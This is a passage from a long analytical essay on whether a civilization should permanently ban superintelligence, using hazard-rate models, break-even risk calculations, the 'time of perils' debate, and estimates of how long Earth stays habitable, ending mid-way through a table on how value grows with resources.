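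That last objection has some merit. Improving the trajectory of the future requires a view about which futures are better, and people disagree deeply about that. The United States, China and Russia would agree not to end the world more easily than they would agree on which values should govern it.

Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker version of the two-cluster assumption. Most changes that people could lock in and that would predictably lead away from the best futures might leave a world less than a tenth as good. Those changes would be existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilization that would use it well and one that would not.

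A reader commenting under *Against Maxipok* makes the more basic complaint that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI down might be safer, but so might pressing on, if it let careful developers solve the problem before reckless ones built something dangerous. Abandoning maxipok would not remove this uncertainty, because anyone who compares expected values needs the same probabilities.

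### A safer but worse future

The distinction between existential and trajectory impact matters most for a ban that makes civilization safer but permanently worse. Suppose that building a technology carries a 20 percent existential risk. A ban would leave a 5 percent risk from other sources and make the future worth 30 percent less if civilization survived, perhaps because enforcement took constant surveillance. Compared with building, the ban has an existential impact of 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15 and a trajectory impact of 0.95 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.285, so its overall impact is −0.135. Under maxipok, civilization should adopt the ban if the poorer future still counts as OK, but building has the higher expected value, at 0.8 against 0.665.

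The ban would be worth adopting if it lowered the quality of the future by less than about 16 percent. The retained share is the restrained civilization's chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the relative quality of its future. Here that is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so p*, the risk above which the ban is worth adopting, is 33.5 percent. Maxipok favors the ban whenever the technology's risk is above 5 percent, so it gives the wrong answer for every risk between 5 and 33.5 percent.

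Maxipok can also go wrong in the other direction. Suppose a future counts as a catastrophe if it is less than a tenth as good as success, the threshold Cotton-Barratt uses. A ban that removed all risk and left a future worth 0.11 of success would be certain to produce an OK outcome. A civilization following maxipok would choose that ban over a technology with a 20 percent risk, accepting 0.11 instead of an expected value of 0.8. If the future under the ban were worth 0.09, the ban would be a certain catastrophe, and the same civilization would build the technology even at a 95 percent risk, choosing an expected value of 0.05 over a guaranteed 0.09.

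A temporary ban can avoid much of this loss. MacAskill and Assadi suggest international agreements that postpone AGI to give people more time to deliberate before they lock anything in, which could make the trajectory impact positive. Ord points out that a gain of just one part in 5 billion in what a civilization achieves in each galaxy would make up for a year's delay.

Maxipok is a reasonable substitute for the full calculation of whether to ban a technology permanently when the future under the ban would be either almost as good as success or almost worthless. If value is proportional to resources and the ban would keep civilization on Earth forever, both methods favor building the technology at nearly any risk. They are most likely to disagree when civilization under the ban would keep a middling share of the value of success, for example by settling some of the galaxies more slowly,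 or by settling most of them under a government built to enforce the ban.

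## One-time risk against continuing risk

Astronauts on a damaged space station face some risk of death every day they stay aboard, and another risk from the descent if they leave. Staying is a state risk, which continues for as long as a condition lasts, while the descent is a transition risk, which people face once as they go through a change. Leaving can be safer even if the descent is much more dangerous than any single day aboard, because the daily risk accumulates.

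Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, since every year they exist brings another chance of war. Building superintelligence would mostly pose a transition risk, which is taken once. A civilization that refuses the transition keeps its state risks, so the value of refusing depends on how long it would survive them.

With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−λt). Adding up the chances of being alive at each future moment gives the expected duration:

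∫ e^(−λt) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = 1/λ

A civilization facing a constant hazard of 1 percent a century would survive for 100 centuries on average. About 37 percent of such civilizations would last longer than that, and about one in twenty would last at least three times as long.

### The hazard-rate break-even

Suppose a restrained civilization produces value v0 each year and faces a hazard rate λ0. If it builds the technology and succeeds, these become v1 and λ1. The expected value of each future is its yearly value multiplied by its expected duration, so V_R = v0/λ0 and V_S = v1/λ1. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the retained share is V_R/V_S, and

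p* = 1 − (v0 × λ1)/(v1 × λ0)

A technology might leave the yearly value unchanged but lower the hazard from 1 percent to 0.1 percent a century, perhaps by preventing wars and engineered plagues. The restrained civilization then lasts 100 centuries on average and the successful one lasts 1,000. The retained share is 0.1, so building is better at any transition risk below 90 percent. If the technology instead raises the hazard from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the retained share is 10 and p* is −900 percent, so the technology is not worth building even if the transition is perfectly safe. It could be worth building only if it also made each year more than ten times as valuable. If it made each year twenty times as valuable, p* would be 50 percent.

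If the yearly value stays the same, a technology is worth building when it cuts the continuing hazard by a larger percentage than the one-time risk of building it. A technology with a 20 percent risk must cut the hazard by more than 20 percent.

λ0 is easy to overstate, because it should include only the risk that remains under a ban. Ord's estimate of existential risk this century, one in six, includes the risk from AI, which a successful ban on AI would remove. Suppose the total risk this century is 20 percent, of which 19 points come from superintelligence. A civilization that enforces a ban faces only the other 1 percent, so using 20 percent as λ0 would make the ban look much worse than it is. λ1 has to include any danger that persists after a successful transition, such as wars between states with superintelligent weapons.

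### The value of one safer century

Ord also devised a simple model of continuing risk, which Adamczewski and the philosopher David Thorstad extended. Each century has the same value v, humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century, and extinction leaves nothing. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives the value of the future as

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

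In this model, whatever the level of risk, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century. Even removing the risk completely gains only v. A higher risk makes survival this century less likely, but it also shortens the expected future after it, and these effects cancel. Removing a risk of r raises the chance of reaching a future worth v/r by r, which gives a gain of r × v/r = v.

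Whether this cap applies to a ban depends on how long the ban reduces the risk. Suppose a ban removes a 20 percent risk this century, but the risk returns to 20 percent in every later century. The future would then be worth 5v. If building left the risk at 20 percent but doubled the value of every century, the future would be worth 8v, so building would be better. If the ban instead cut the risk to 10 percent in every century, the future would be worth 9v, and the ban would be better.

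The cap also rises if later centuries are worth more. Thorstad considers value that grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilization settling star systems in every direction. He finds that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 present centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and about 75 million if it is 0.2 percent. People who think humanity is in great danger every century should therefore value a cut in one century's risk less than people who think humanity is fairly safe.

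*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) calculates that humanity would need an existential risk below about two in a million per century to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years. The paper also recalculates the benefits of a hypothetical $250 billion program to prevent biological catastrophes. In its most favorable version, the program costs 12.5 cents for each year of life it saves. If the total risk from all sources is 20 percent a century, the cost rises to about $50, because other catastrophes would destroy many of the same lives. The same correction applies to the benefits of giving up a single technology.

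### The time of perils

A long future is possible despite high present risk if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", when a civilization has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. On this hypothesis, the risk stays high for some centuries and then falls very low.

In Thorstad's version of the model, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent per century afterwards. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only three centuries, because humanity will probably die out before it ended. If the dangerous period is short but the later risk is 1 percent per century, the cut is worth less than two centuries.

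The hypothesis also implies a break-even risk for a technology that would end the danger immediately. The table assumes that the technology, if it succeeds, lowers the hazard to 0.01 percent a century, that a civilization that forgoes it reaches the same hazard when the dangerous period ends, and that every century of survival is equally valuable.

| Length of the dangerous period without the technology | p* if the hazard is 1% a century | p* if the hazard is 20% a century |
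|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 2% | 36% |
| 5 centuries | 5% | 67% |
| 10 centuries | 9% | 89% |
| 20 centuries | 18% | 99% |
| 50 centuries | 39% | over 99.9% |

These figures nearly equal the chance that the restrained civilization dies during the dangerous period. If that period would never end without the technology, p* would be 99 percent even at a hazard of 1 percent a century. A civilization deciding whether to give up superintelligence therefore needs to know how dangerous its world would be without superintelligence, and whether anything else would make that world safe.

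Thorstad doubts three explanations of how the danger might end. The first is that humanity might become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and tests a specific example, greater international unity. A world government would protect 20 times as many people as a country with 5 percent of the world's population. It might therefore give survival 20 times as much importance, but the hypothesis requires risk to fall by a far larger factor.

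Wealth might also make the risk fall after an initial rise, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they might spend enough on safety to reduce the risk. Thorstad objects that Leopold Aschenbrenner's early version of the argument treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who expect catastrophe mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them toward it. And governments may spend too little, because each country would prefer the others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

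Settling other planets might also help, but mainly against natural disasters, which Ord thinks pose only about a one in ten thousand risk per century. Thorstad sees no reason why a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. He accepts that distance might protect a civilization spread over many star systems, but thinks reaching that stage would take many millennia.

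Some of these doubts have good replies. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the economic model so that technology itself raises the hazard, and the risk can still rise and then fall. They believe this answers Thorstad's criticism of the earlier version. Engineers have also made aircraft and computers thousands of times more reliable, so a very large reduction in risk is not absurd, although nobody could learn from extinction the way engineers learn from a crash. The assumption that the danger is permanent also needs defending. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the risk cannot always have been 20 percent a century. If technology has raised it recently, it could stay high, rise and fall repeatedly, or fall after a single dangerous period, and we can't tell which to expect from history alone.

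Thorstad's three doubts concern wisdom, wealth and space settlement, the routes out of the time of perils that would remain open to a civilization without superintelligence. He explicitly leaves aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity capable of managing the risks. Doubting the time of perils can therefore support either choice, depending on whether superintelligence would lower the hazard. If the other three routes all fail and superintelligence would work, relinquishment leaves humanity in permanent danger and p* is close to 100 percent. If superintelligence would fail too, the retained share is close to 1, and building is worth very little risk unless it makes life much better.

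### Other patterns of risk

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, extends the simple model to other patterns of risk. Its model works in years instead of centuries and lets a safety measure last for any length of time. It covers constant risk, one dangerous period, two dangerous periods separated by a calmer one, and risk that declines exponentially.

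The table gives the value of cutting extinction risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years, assuming every year of survival is equally valuable. The unit is a year of life in today's world.

| Pattern of risk | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4 hours |
| One dangerous period | 3.2 days |
| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days |
| Exponentially declining | 4.6 hours |

A second dangerous period reduces the value by only about a fifth to a quarter. Growth assumptions matter much more. With one dangerous period and value that grows with the cube of time, the same five-year cut is worth about 55,000 years of today's world.

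The value of a measure also depends on how long it reduces risk. If there is one dangerous period, extending the reduction from five years to 50 makes it ten times as valuable, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 increases its value by only half. If there are two dangerous periods, extending it from 500 years to 2,000 more than doubles its value, probably because the longer measure also covers the later danger. A ban on a technology that is dangerous during only one period therefore need not be permanent to achieve most of its benefit. Muñoz Morán thinks few measures will reduce risk for more than 50 years, since politics and technology change and other people may eventually take similar action.

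Muñoz Morán also proves that the expected value of an endless future is finite if the risk settles at any level above zero, provided that value does not grow exponentially without limit. But if the risk falls toward zero quickly enough, a civilization has some chance of never being destroyed, and its expected duration is infinite. The formula with 1/λ no longer works, but the civilization can compare its chances of permanent survival with and without the technology. If its hazard without the technology starts at 1 percent a century and falls by a tenth of its level every century, its total chance of destruction over all time is about 10 percent. Even a technology that immediately brought perfect safety would then be worth at most about a 10 percent risk, if the years were equally good either way.

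### Averaging over uncertain hazards

Nobody knows the hazard rate, and averaging the possible rates gives the wrong answer. Suppose a restrained civilization has an even chance of facing a hazard of 1 percent or 0.01 percent a century. It would last 100 centuries in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so its expected duration is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,050 centuries

The average hazard is 0.505 percent per century, which would imply an expected future of about 198 centuries. The correct figure is larger because the safe case lengthens the average much more than the dangerous case shortens it. Survival is also evidence about the hazard. A civilization would be very likely to survive 500 centuries at the lower rate and very unlikely to at the higher one, so one that was still alive by then could be about 99 percent sure that its hazard was low.

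The choice between average hazard and expected duration can reverse a decision about a ban. Suppose a technology would certainly give a civilization a hazard of 0.1 percent a century, or an expected 1,000 centuries, without changing the value of each century. If we use the restrained civilization's average hazard, the break-even risk p* is about 80 percent. If we use its expected duration, the retained share is 5.05, which means the future without the technology is worth about five times as much as the future with it. The civilization should then refuse the technology even if building it is completely safe.

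The same effect can favor building superintelligence. A 1 percent chance that it would cut the hazard to one in a million per century adds 10,000 centuries to the expected future after success, more than the entire expected future of the restrained civilization. Physical limits on survival would make such extreme cases count for less. Within those limits, the comparison depends heavily on which choice is more likely to lead to an exceptionally low hazard, and estimates of the typical hazard are little help in judging that.

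### When to stop waiting

A civilization that decides against building now can still build later, when the transition may be safer. Suppose first that only the future after a successful transition matters. If p(T) is the transition risk in year T and λ0 is the yearly background hazard, the chance of reaching that future is

e^(−λ0 × T) × (1 − p(T))

Waiting another year reduces the chance of still being alive to build, but may raise the chance that building succeeds. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of success is greater than the yearly background hazard. The best time to build is when the two are equal.

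Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and safety research reduces the transition risk by 10 percent of its current level each year. The civilization should then wait until the transition risk falls to about 1 percent. If that risk starts at 20 percent, waiting takes about 30 years and gives a 96 percent overall chance of success, compared with 80 percent if the civilization builds immediately. A government that feared for its own survival might face a hazard of 1 percent a year, and would stop waiting when the transition risk reached about 9 percent. Bostrom applies similar reasoning to individuals, whose yearly risk of death is much higher than humanity's.

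If life before the transition also has value, the break-even risk enters the rule. Waiting another year is worthwhile if

yearly fall in p > λ0 × (p* − p)

The gap between p* and p measures how much better building now is than never building. A civilization that waits another year has a chance λ0 of losing that advantage by dying before it builds. When p is above p*, the right side is negative, so waiting is better even if safety has stopped improving. A permanent ban is therefore best only if the risk can never fall below p*. If safety research can get it below p*, a long pause followed by building is better.

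This rule assumes that people know the transition risk and that research keeps reducing it while they wait. If they could learn to build safely only by building more capable systems, a pause might add background risk without making the transition safer.

### Growth and the dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the pace of technology as a whole. In their first model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If technology passes through a dangerous stage, faster progress shortens that stage and so lowers the total risk, even if the yearly risk rises sooner. Stopping forever at any stage where the yearly risk is above zero makes an eventual catastrophe certain. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs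 again, and enough such shocks would presumably end in disaster.

Their second model adds a planner who can sacrifice consumption for safety. Whether the planner eventually makes the world safe depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If it loses value fast enough that utility has a ceiling, the planner gives up enough consumption for civilization to have a chance of surviving forever. In one simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for about 25 years and then falls, and the chance of permanent survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. They assumed the parameter values and caution that poor policy could weaken or reverse the benefit of faster growth.

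The result changes if the danger comes from developing technologies rather than from having them. Complete stagnation is then the safest policy because it avoids all further experiments. Speeding up doesn't change the total risk if each experiment is equally risky at any pace, but it raises the risk if running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another.

Real technologies carry both kinds of risk. A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), *Existential Risk and Growth*, finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. A commentary in the business publication 2PM, *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), quotes the paper's conclusion that "as long as there is any state risk at all, [this rate] remains positive". The commentary treats this as an argument against slowing down in general,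 but slowing down reduces the risk if technology is already advancing faster than the safest rate.

A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that a civilization still in a fairly safe position might do better to stop there than to go through a very dangerous stage. The hazard-rate formula shows when this is right. Suppose stopping leaves a hazard of 0.1 percent a century, and going on means a 70 percent chance of extinction before the danger passes. The civilization should continue if the later hazard is 0.01 percent, which makes p* 90 percent, but stop if it is 0.05 percent, which makes p* 50 percent.

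These arguments concern progress in general, but a society may give up only one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens could reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. A ban on superintelligence could work the same way if it left other safety research intact, but it would be more dangerous if it slowed that research too. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, halving the pace of all technology would double the time spent at each stage and lower the chance of permanent survival from 65 percent to at most 42 percent. If a ban had that effect, and the banned technology didn't affect the hazard apart from its transition risk, building it would give a better chance of survival at any transition risk below 35 percent.

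## How long a civilization confined to Earth would last

The retained share depends partly on how long a restrained civilization can expect to last. If it stays on Earth, a natural disaster or its own weapons could destroy it at any time, and the brightening Sun will eventually make the planet uninhabitable. Superintelligence might have protected it from all these dangers, so its lifespan also depends on which defenses it can build by other means.

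### Natural disasters

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if the natural risk of extinction were high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this fact to put an upper bound on that risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years, so they conclude that the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is 10 percent, so the risk is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, lowers the probable bound to 1 in 870,000, but this treats the whole genus as having survived even though several of its species, such as *Homo erectus*, died out.

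These figures are upper bounds because a long record of survival is compatible with almost any low risk. A species with a yearly extinction risk of one in a million would have an 82 percent chance of surviving 200,000 years, and one with a risk of one in 100 million would have a 99.8 percent chance. We can hardly tell from humanity's record which of these risks is closer to ours, although the first implies an average future of a million years and the second a hundred million.

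The record might also mislead because only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can study its own past. Scientists would therefore find a record of survival even on a very dangerous planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if science could arise at any time, the few species that developed it on dangerous planets would have done so early. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. The species that reach science would then do so after about 1,000 years, and would look back on a history much shorter than our 200,000 years. In this model, even the worst case raises the near-certain bound only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

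The argument fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every species with scientists would then have survived that long, however dangerous its planet. A long chain of slow steps leading to science would have a similar effect. The team finds such models implausible. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in 500 million (their paper gives one in 200 million), and they doubt that an early start to science could be less likely than that. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

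Ord's 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year, is an estimate rather than a bound, and it covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. He discussed it in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast about his book *The Precipice*. Fossil evidence suggests a similar level of risk. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and species of early humans and their close relatives typically lasted roughly a million years. Modern people may be safer than their ancestors, who lived only in Africa for most of the species' history and so could have died out from a disaster on one continent. Disease may be an exception, because air travel helps it spread.

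### The brightening Sun

The Sun will be about 9 percent brighter in a billion years, but the weathering of rock should offset much of the warming. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain and reacts with silicate rock, rivers carry the products to the sea, and the carbon ends up in seafloor rock until volcanoes release it. Warmth speeds up the reaction, so as the Sun brightens, weathering will remove more carbon dioxide from the air and weaken the greenhouse effect.

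But plants need that carbon dioxide. Most species stop growing when it falls below roughly 150 parts per million, compared with a little over 400 today. A minority, including corn and sugar cane, can manage on 10 parts per million or less. Plants eventually starve if the thermostat is strong and overheat if it is weak.

*The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021) estimates how long the air will keep its oxygen, which comes from photosynthesis. Ozaki and Reinhard ran a model of Earth's chemistry and climate about 400,000 times from 600 million years ago to the present, varying the assumptions. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended in conditions like today's and continued those into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above 1 percent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.14 billion. It fell below 10 percent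 only about 30 million years before that. People need far more than 10 percent of today's oxygen, so the air would become unbreathable somewhat earlier.

Land plants will last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, according to Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*. Most earlier researchers, including Ozaki and Reinhard, assumed that carbon dioxide's reaction with rock speeds up steeply as the climate warms. Graham and colleagues cite recent evidence for a gentler response. In their main case, it takes 31°C of warming to make the reaction 2.7 times as fast, against about 14°C in an influential older model. Carbon dioxide in the air therefore falls more slowly. It even rises for a time, because declining plants put less carbon dioxide into the soil, which slows the reaction. The plants eventually die from heat rather than from a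 lack of carbon dioxide.

They also assume hardier plants, which can live on 2.9 parts per million of carbon dioxide and at up to 65°C, instead of the usual 50°C. The 65°C limit is based on a grass that can survive that heat at its roots ten hours a day for weeks, but only with the help of a fungus that carries a virus. Using the usual limit for either carbon dioxide or heat can shorten the time plants have left by a few hundred million years.

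The oxygen collapse in Ozaki and Reinhard's model results largely from plants running out of carbon dioxide, which doesn't happen in the main case of Graham and colleagues. If that case is correct, oxygen might last longer too, although both studies could be right, since one is about oxygen and the other about plants. The model used by Graham and colleagues cannot test whether oxygen would last longer because it fixes oxygen at today's level. A better test would need a three-dimensional climate model with full oxygen chemistry, which *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) recommends for studies of Earth's future habitability.

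Later work mostly supports the longer estimate for plants. In *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025) included chemical reactions on the ocean floor and random changes in volcanic activity. The reactions could shorten the plants' future by about 300 million years if the reactions respond strongly to heat. Small volcanic variations rarely mattered, but variations as large as those in reconstructions of the past ended a sizeable share of simulations early. Zhu and colleagues still think a future of more than a billion years is likely.

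In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) used a three-dimensional climate model and found less warming than most simpler models do. Plants lasted 1.35 to 1.84 billion years with a strong thermostat and 1.68 to 1.87 billion with a weak one, depending on how hardy the plants were. Another team's three-dimensional model suggests that Earth could start losing its oceans to runaway heating in only 1.1 billion years. An upper limit of 1 to 2 billion years fits nearly all of this work.

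### Combining the two limits

If a civilization with a constant yearly hazard λ must end after T years, the sum that gave an expected duration of 1/λ stops at T:

∫ e^(−λt) dt, from t = 0 to T, = (1 − e^(−λT))/λ

The expected lifetime is almost exactly 1/λ when the hazard λ is high, and the ceiling T makes practically no difference. It is close to T when the hazard is very low. The shift from one to the other happens around λ = 1/T, which is about one in a billion per year.

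The table uses the two main estimates of the ceiling. The last column shows the break-even probability, p*, if superintelligence would remove every danger except the Sun but leave the civilization on Earth, with each year no better than before. This column uses the lower ceiling and assumes that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value.

| Yearly hazard without superintelligence | Expected years, ceiling of 1.08 billion | Expected years, ceiling of 1.86 billion | p* |
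|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 100 million | 91% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 660 million | 844 million | 39% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1.02 billion | 1.70 billion | 5% |

At Ord's figure for natural risk, one in a million per year, a civilization would have less than one chance in 10^400 of surviving to either date, so the disagreement about the ceiling doesn't matter.

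Bringing the annual hazard below one in a billion would be hard. At the frequencies that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, Earth would have about 30 enormous volcanic episodes in a billion years, of the kind that scientists link to past mass extinctions, and about 170 impacts by asteroids at least 5 kilometers across. To keep the hazard from the volcanic episodes alone below that level, people would need at least a 97 percent chance of surviving each one.

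The ceiling does matter if the hazard is uncertain. Suppose a civilization has a 99 percent chance of facing an annual hazard of one in a million, and a 1 percent chance of having reduced it to one in 10 billion. Its expected duration is about 11 million years, with about 90 percent of that coming from the 1 percent case. Without the ceiling, its expected duration would be about 101 million years.

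### Dangers that remain under a ban

Humanity's long survival is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which earlier people never faced. Ord estimates the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 for a group that includes nanotechnology and lasting dystopias. He gives 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. These add up to about 9 percent, not counting his 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. On his figures, a ban on superintelligence would remove only about half of the total risk. If the other half stayed at that level, a civilization with such a ban would last about 1,100 years on average.

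Ord, who accepts a version of the time of perils hypothesis, does not expect the risk to stay this high for many centuries. He also warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that his estimates might be wrong by a factor of 10 to 50. Even if the risk were 50 times lower and stayed there, civilization would last only about 57,000 years on average, far less than the million years that natural disasters would allow.

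Forecasters disagree even more about engineered pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts predictions from a forecasting tournament into yearly extinction risks for the period when such pandemics are possible. Specialists' predictions imply a risk of about 1 in 4,400, while those of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, imply about 1 in 625,000. A civilization facing only this danger would last about 140 times as long under the superforecasters' estimate as under the specialists'.

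Killing everyone is difficult. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all people across a wide range of environments and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Ord therefore rates nuclear war as much less dangerous than engineered pandemics, whose designers might aim to kill everyone. Nuclear war could still be a larger danger than natural hazards. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their near-certain upper bound on natural risk.

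The institutions that enforce the ban could also fail. If they have a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing each year, the ban will last about 1,000 years on average. If the annual chance of natural extinction is one in a million, the ban is about 1,000 times as likely to end because its institutions collapse. To last a million years, it would need institutions far more durable than any government in history. A nuclear war could also end the ban without killing everyone, and the survivors' descendants might rediscover the technology after forgetting why their ancestors gave it up.

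A ban might also change the other dangers. Governments able to monitor AI chips everywhere might be better at controlling dangerous pathogens, but enforcing the ban with military strikes could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Defenses without superintelligence

A restrained civilization could probably handle most asteroids. By 2020 astronomers had found about 95 percent of the roughly 920 near-Earth asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometers across, and thought they had found all four of the larger ones. An asteroid of 10 kilometers or more hits Earth in about one century in 1.5 million. No existing method could deflect one big enough to cause human extinction, but early warning would make deflection easier, because a small push moves an asteroid farther off course the longer it travels afterward. Comets are harder to stop because they are fast and difficult to see until they approach.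 There is no obvious reason better telescopes and spacecraft would require superintelligence, and the civilization would probably have many thousands of years to build them.

Supervolcanic eruptions are less predictable, because nobody has observed the signs that precede one. Ord puts the chance of one at about 1 in 200 per century. He worries that trying to prevent an eruption could make one more likely, which is a serious objection when the risk of extinction is already so low. Preparing to survive seems safer. Supervolcanoes, large asteroids and nuclear wars would all do much of their damage by filling the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight and ruin harvests. Stored food and ways of producing food without much sun would help against all three.

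Defending against engineered diseases is more urgent, and a restrained civilization might miss superintelligence most here. It could improve disease surveillance, quarantine and vaccines, but someone designing a weapon could try to defeat each of them. Even if the specialists' estimate of the risk is right, the civilization would have only a few thousand years on average to make itself safe.

A civilization would have much more time to respond to the brightening Sun. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention reflective particles in the atmosphere, sunshades in space, moving Earth's orbit and removing mass from the Sun as possible responses. A shade that offset the extra sunlight a billion years from now would need an area of at least 10 million square kilometers, roughly that of Canada. It might also preserve the oxygen, since the long-term decline disappeared when Ozaki and Reinhard reran their model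 with a Sun of constant brightness. But people would have to maintain the shade indefinitely. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations, losing it a billion years from now would eventually warm the planet by about 13°C if carbon dioxide were still at today's level.

Settling another world would provide some insurance against disasters on Earth, if the settlers could survive without supplies from home. A restrained civilization could attempt this with rockets and life-support systems, and try again after failures. Settlements in the solar system would still depend on the Sun, which will swell into a red giant in about 5 billion years, so lasting much longer would require moving to other stars.

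## How much of the possible value a restrained civilization keeps

A restrained civilization that lasted a billion years on Earth would use only a tiny fraction of the matter and energy that superintelligence might make available. The value it would lose depends on its share of the reachable resources and on how value grows with resources. Two people who agree that such a civilization would never leave the solar system could still disagree about whether it keeps half the value of a successful future or almost none.

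### How far it could reach

In the naive estimate, the restrained civilization keeps one star system out of 10^22. That is too high for people who never leave Earth, which receives only about a two-billionth of the Sun's output. But a ban on superintelligence does not forbid space travel. Ships moving at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, far less time than Earth will stay habitable. The Milky Way is only one of about 20 billion reachable galaxies, but later ships travelling between galaxies at a tenth of the speed of light could reach about a thousandth of the matter in those galaxies.

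Suppose a restrained civilization has a 1 percent chance of eventually settling that thousandth of the resources, and otherwise stays in the solar system. Its expected share is one part in 100,000, since the solar system adds practically nothing. If value is proportional to resources, it keeps the same share of the possible value, so p* is 99.999 percent. On the same assumption, the civilization should refuse a technology with a 20 percent risk only if its expected share was above 80 percent. Even if it was certain to settle space, its ships would have to be at least 93 percent as fast as those of a successful civilization, because the amount of matter within reach grows with roughly the cube of a ship's speed. With equally fast ships, it would need better than an 80 percent chance of settling space.

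### How value could grow with resources

Many people think that value grows more slowly than resources do. One way to model this is to raise resources to a power k between 0 and 1. If R is the restrained civilization's share of the resources, then

a = R^k

If value is proportional to resources raised to the power k, then with k at 0.5, a hundred times the resources produce ten times the value. With k at 0.1, a civilization that stays in one star system out of 10^22 keeps about 0.6 percent of the possible value. It keeps half only if k is about 0.014, in which case a tenfold increase in resources adds just 3 percent to the value of the future. Keeping 80 percent, enough to justify giving up a technology with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, requires a k of about 0.0044.

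On a logarithmic view, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. If value is the logarithm of the number of people, and each star system supports 10^11 people, one system has a value of 11 and the whole reachable universe has a value of 33, so a civilization that stays in one system keeps a third of the possible value. This share depends on the unit used to count resources, because a logarithm measures size relative to that unit. To keep 80 percent, a civilization would need 10^88 units in the solar system, which contains only about 10^57 atoms. A logarithmic view therefore cannot justify refusing a 20 percent risk if the civilization stays in one star system.

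A bounded view puts a ceiling on value. A simple version is

value = x / (x + h)

where x is the resources used well and h is the amount at which value reaches half the ceiling. The table gives p* for each view, assuming that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value and that both civilizations survive equally long and use their resources equally well.

| How value grows | One star system | The Milky Way | A thousandth of reachable matter |
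|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | about 100% | about 100% | 99.9% |
| Power of 0.5 | about 100% | about 100% | 97% |
| Power of 0.1 | 99.4% | 91% | 50% |
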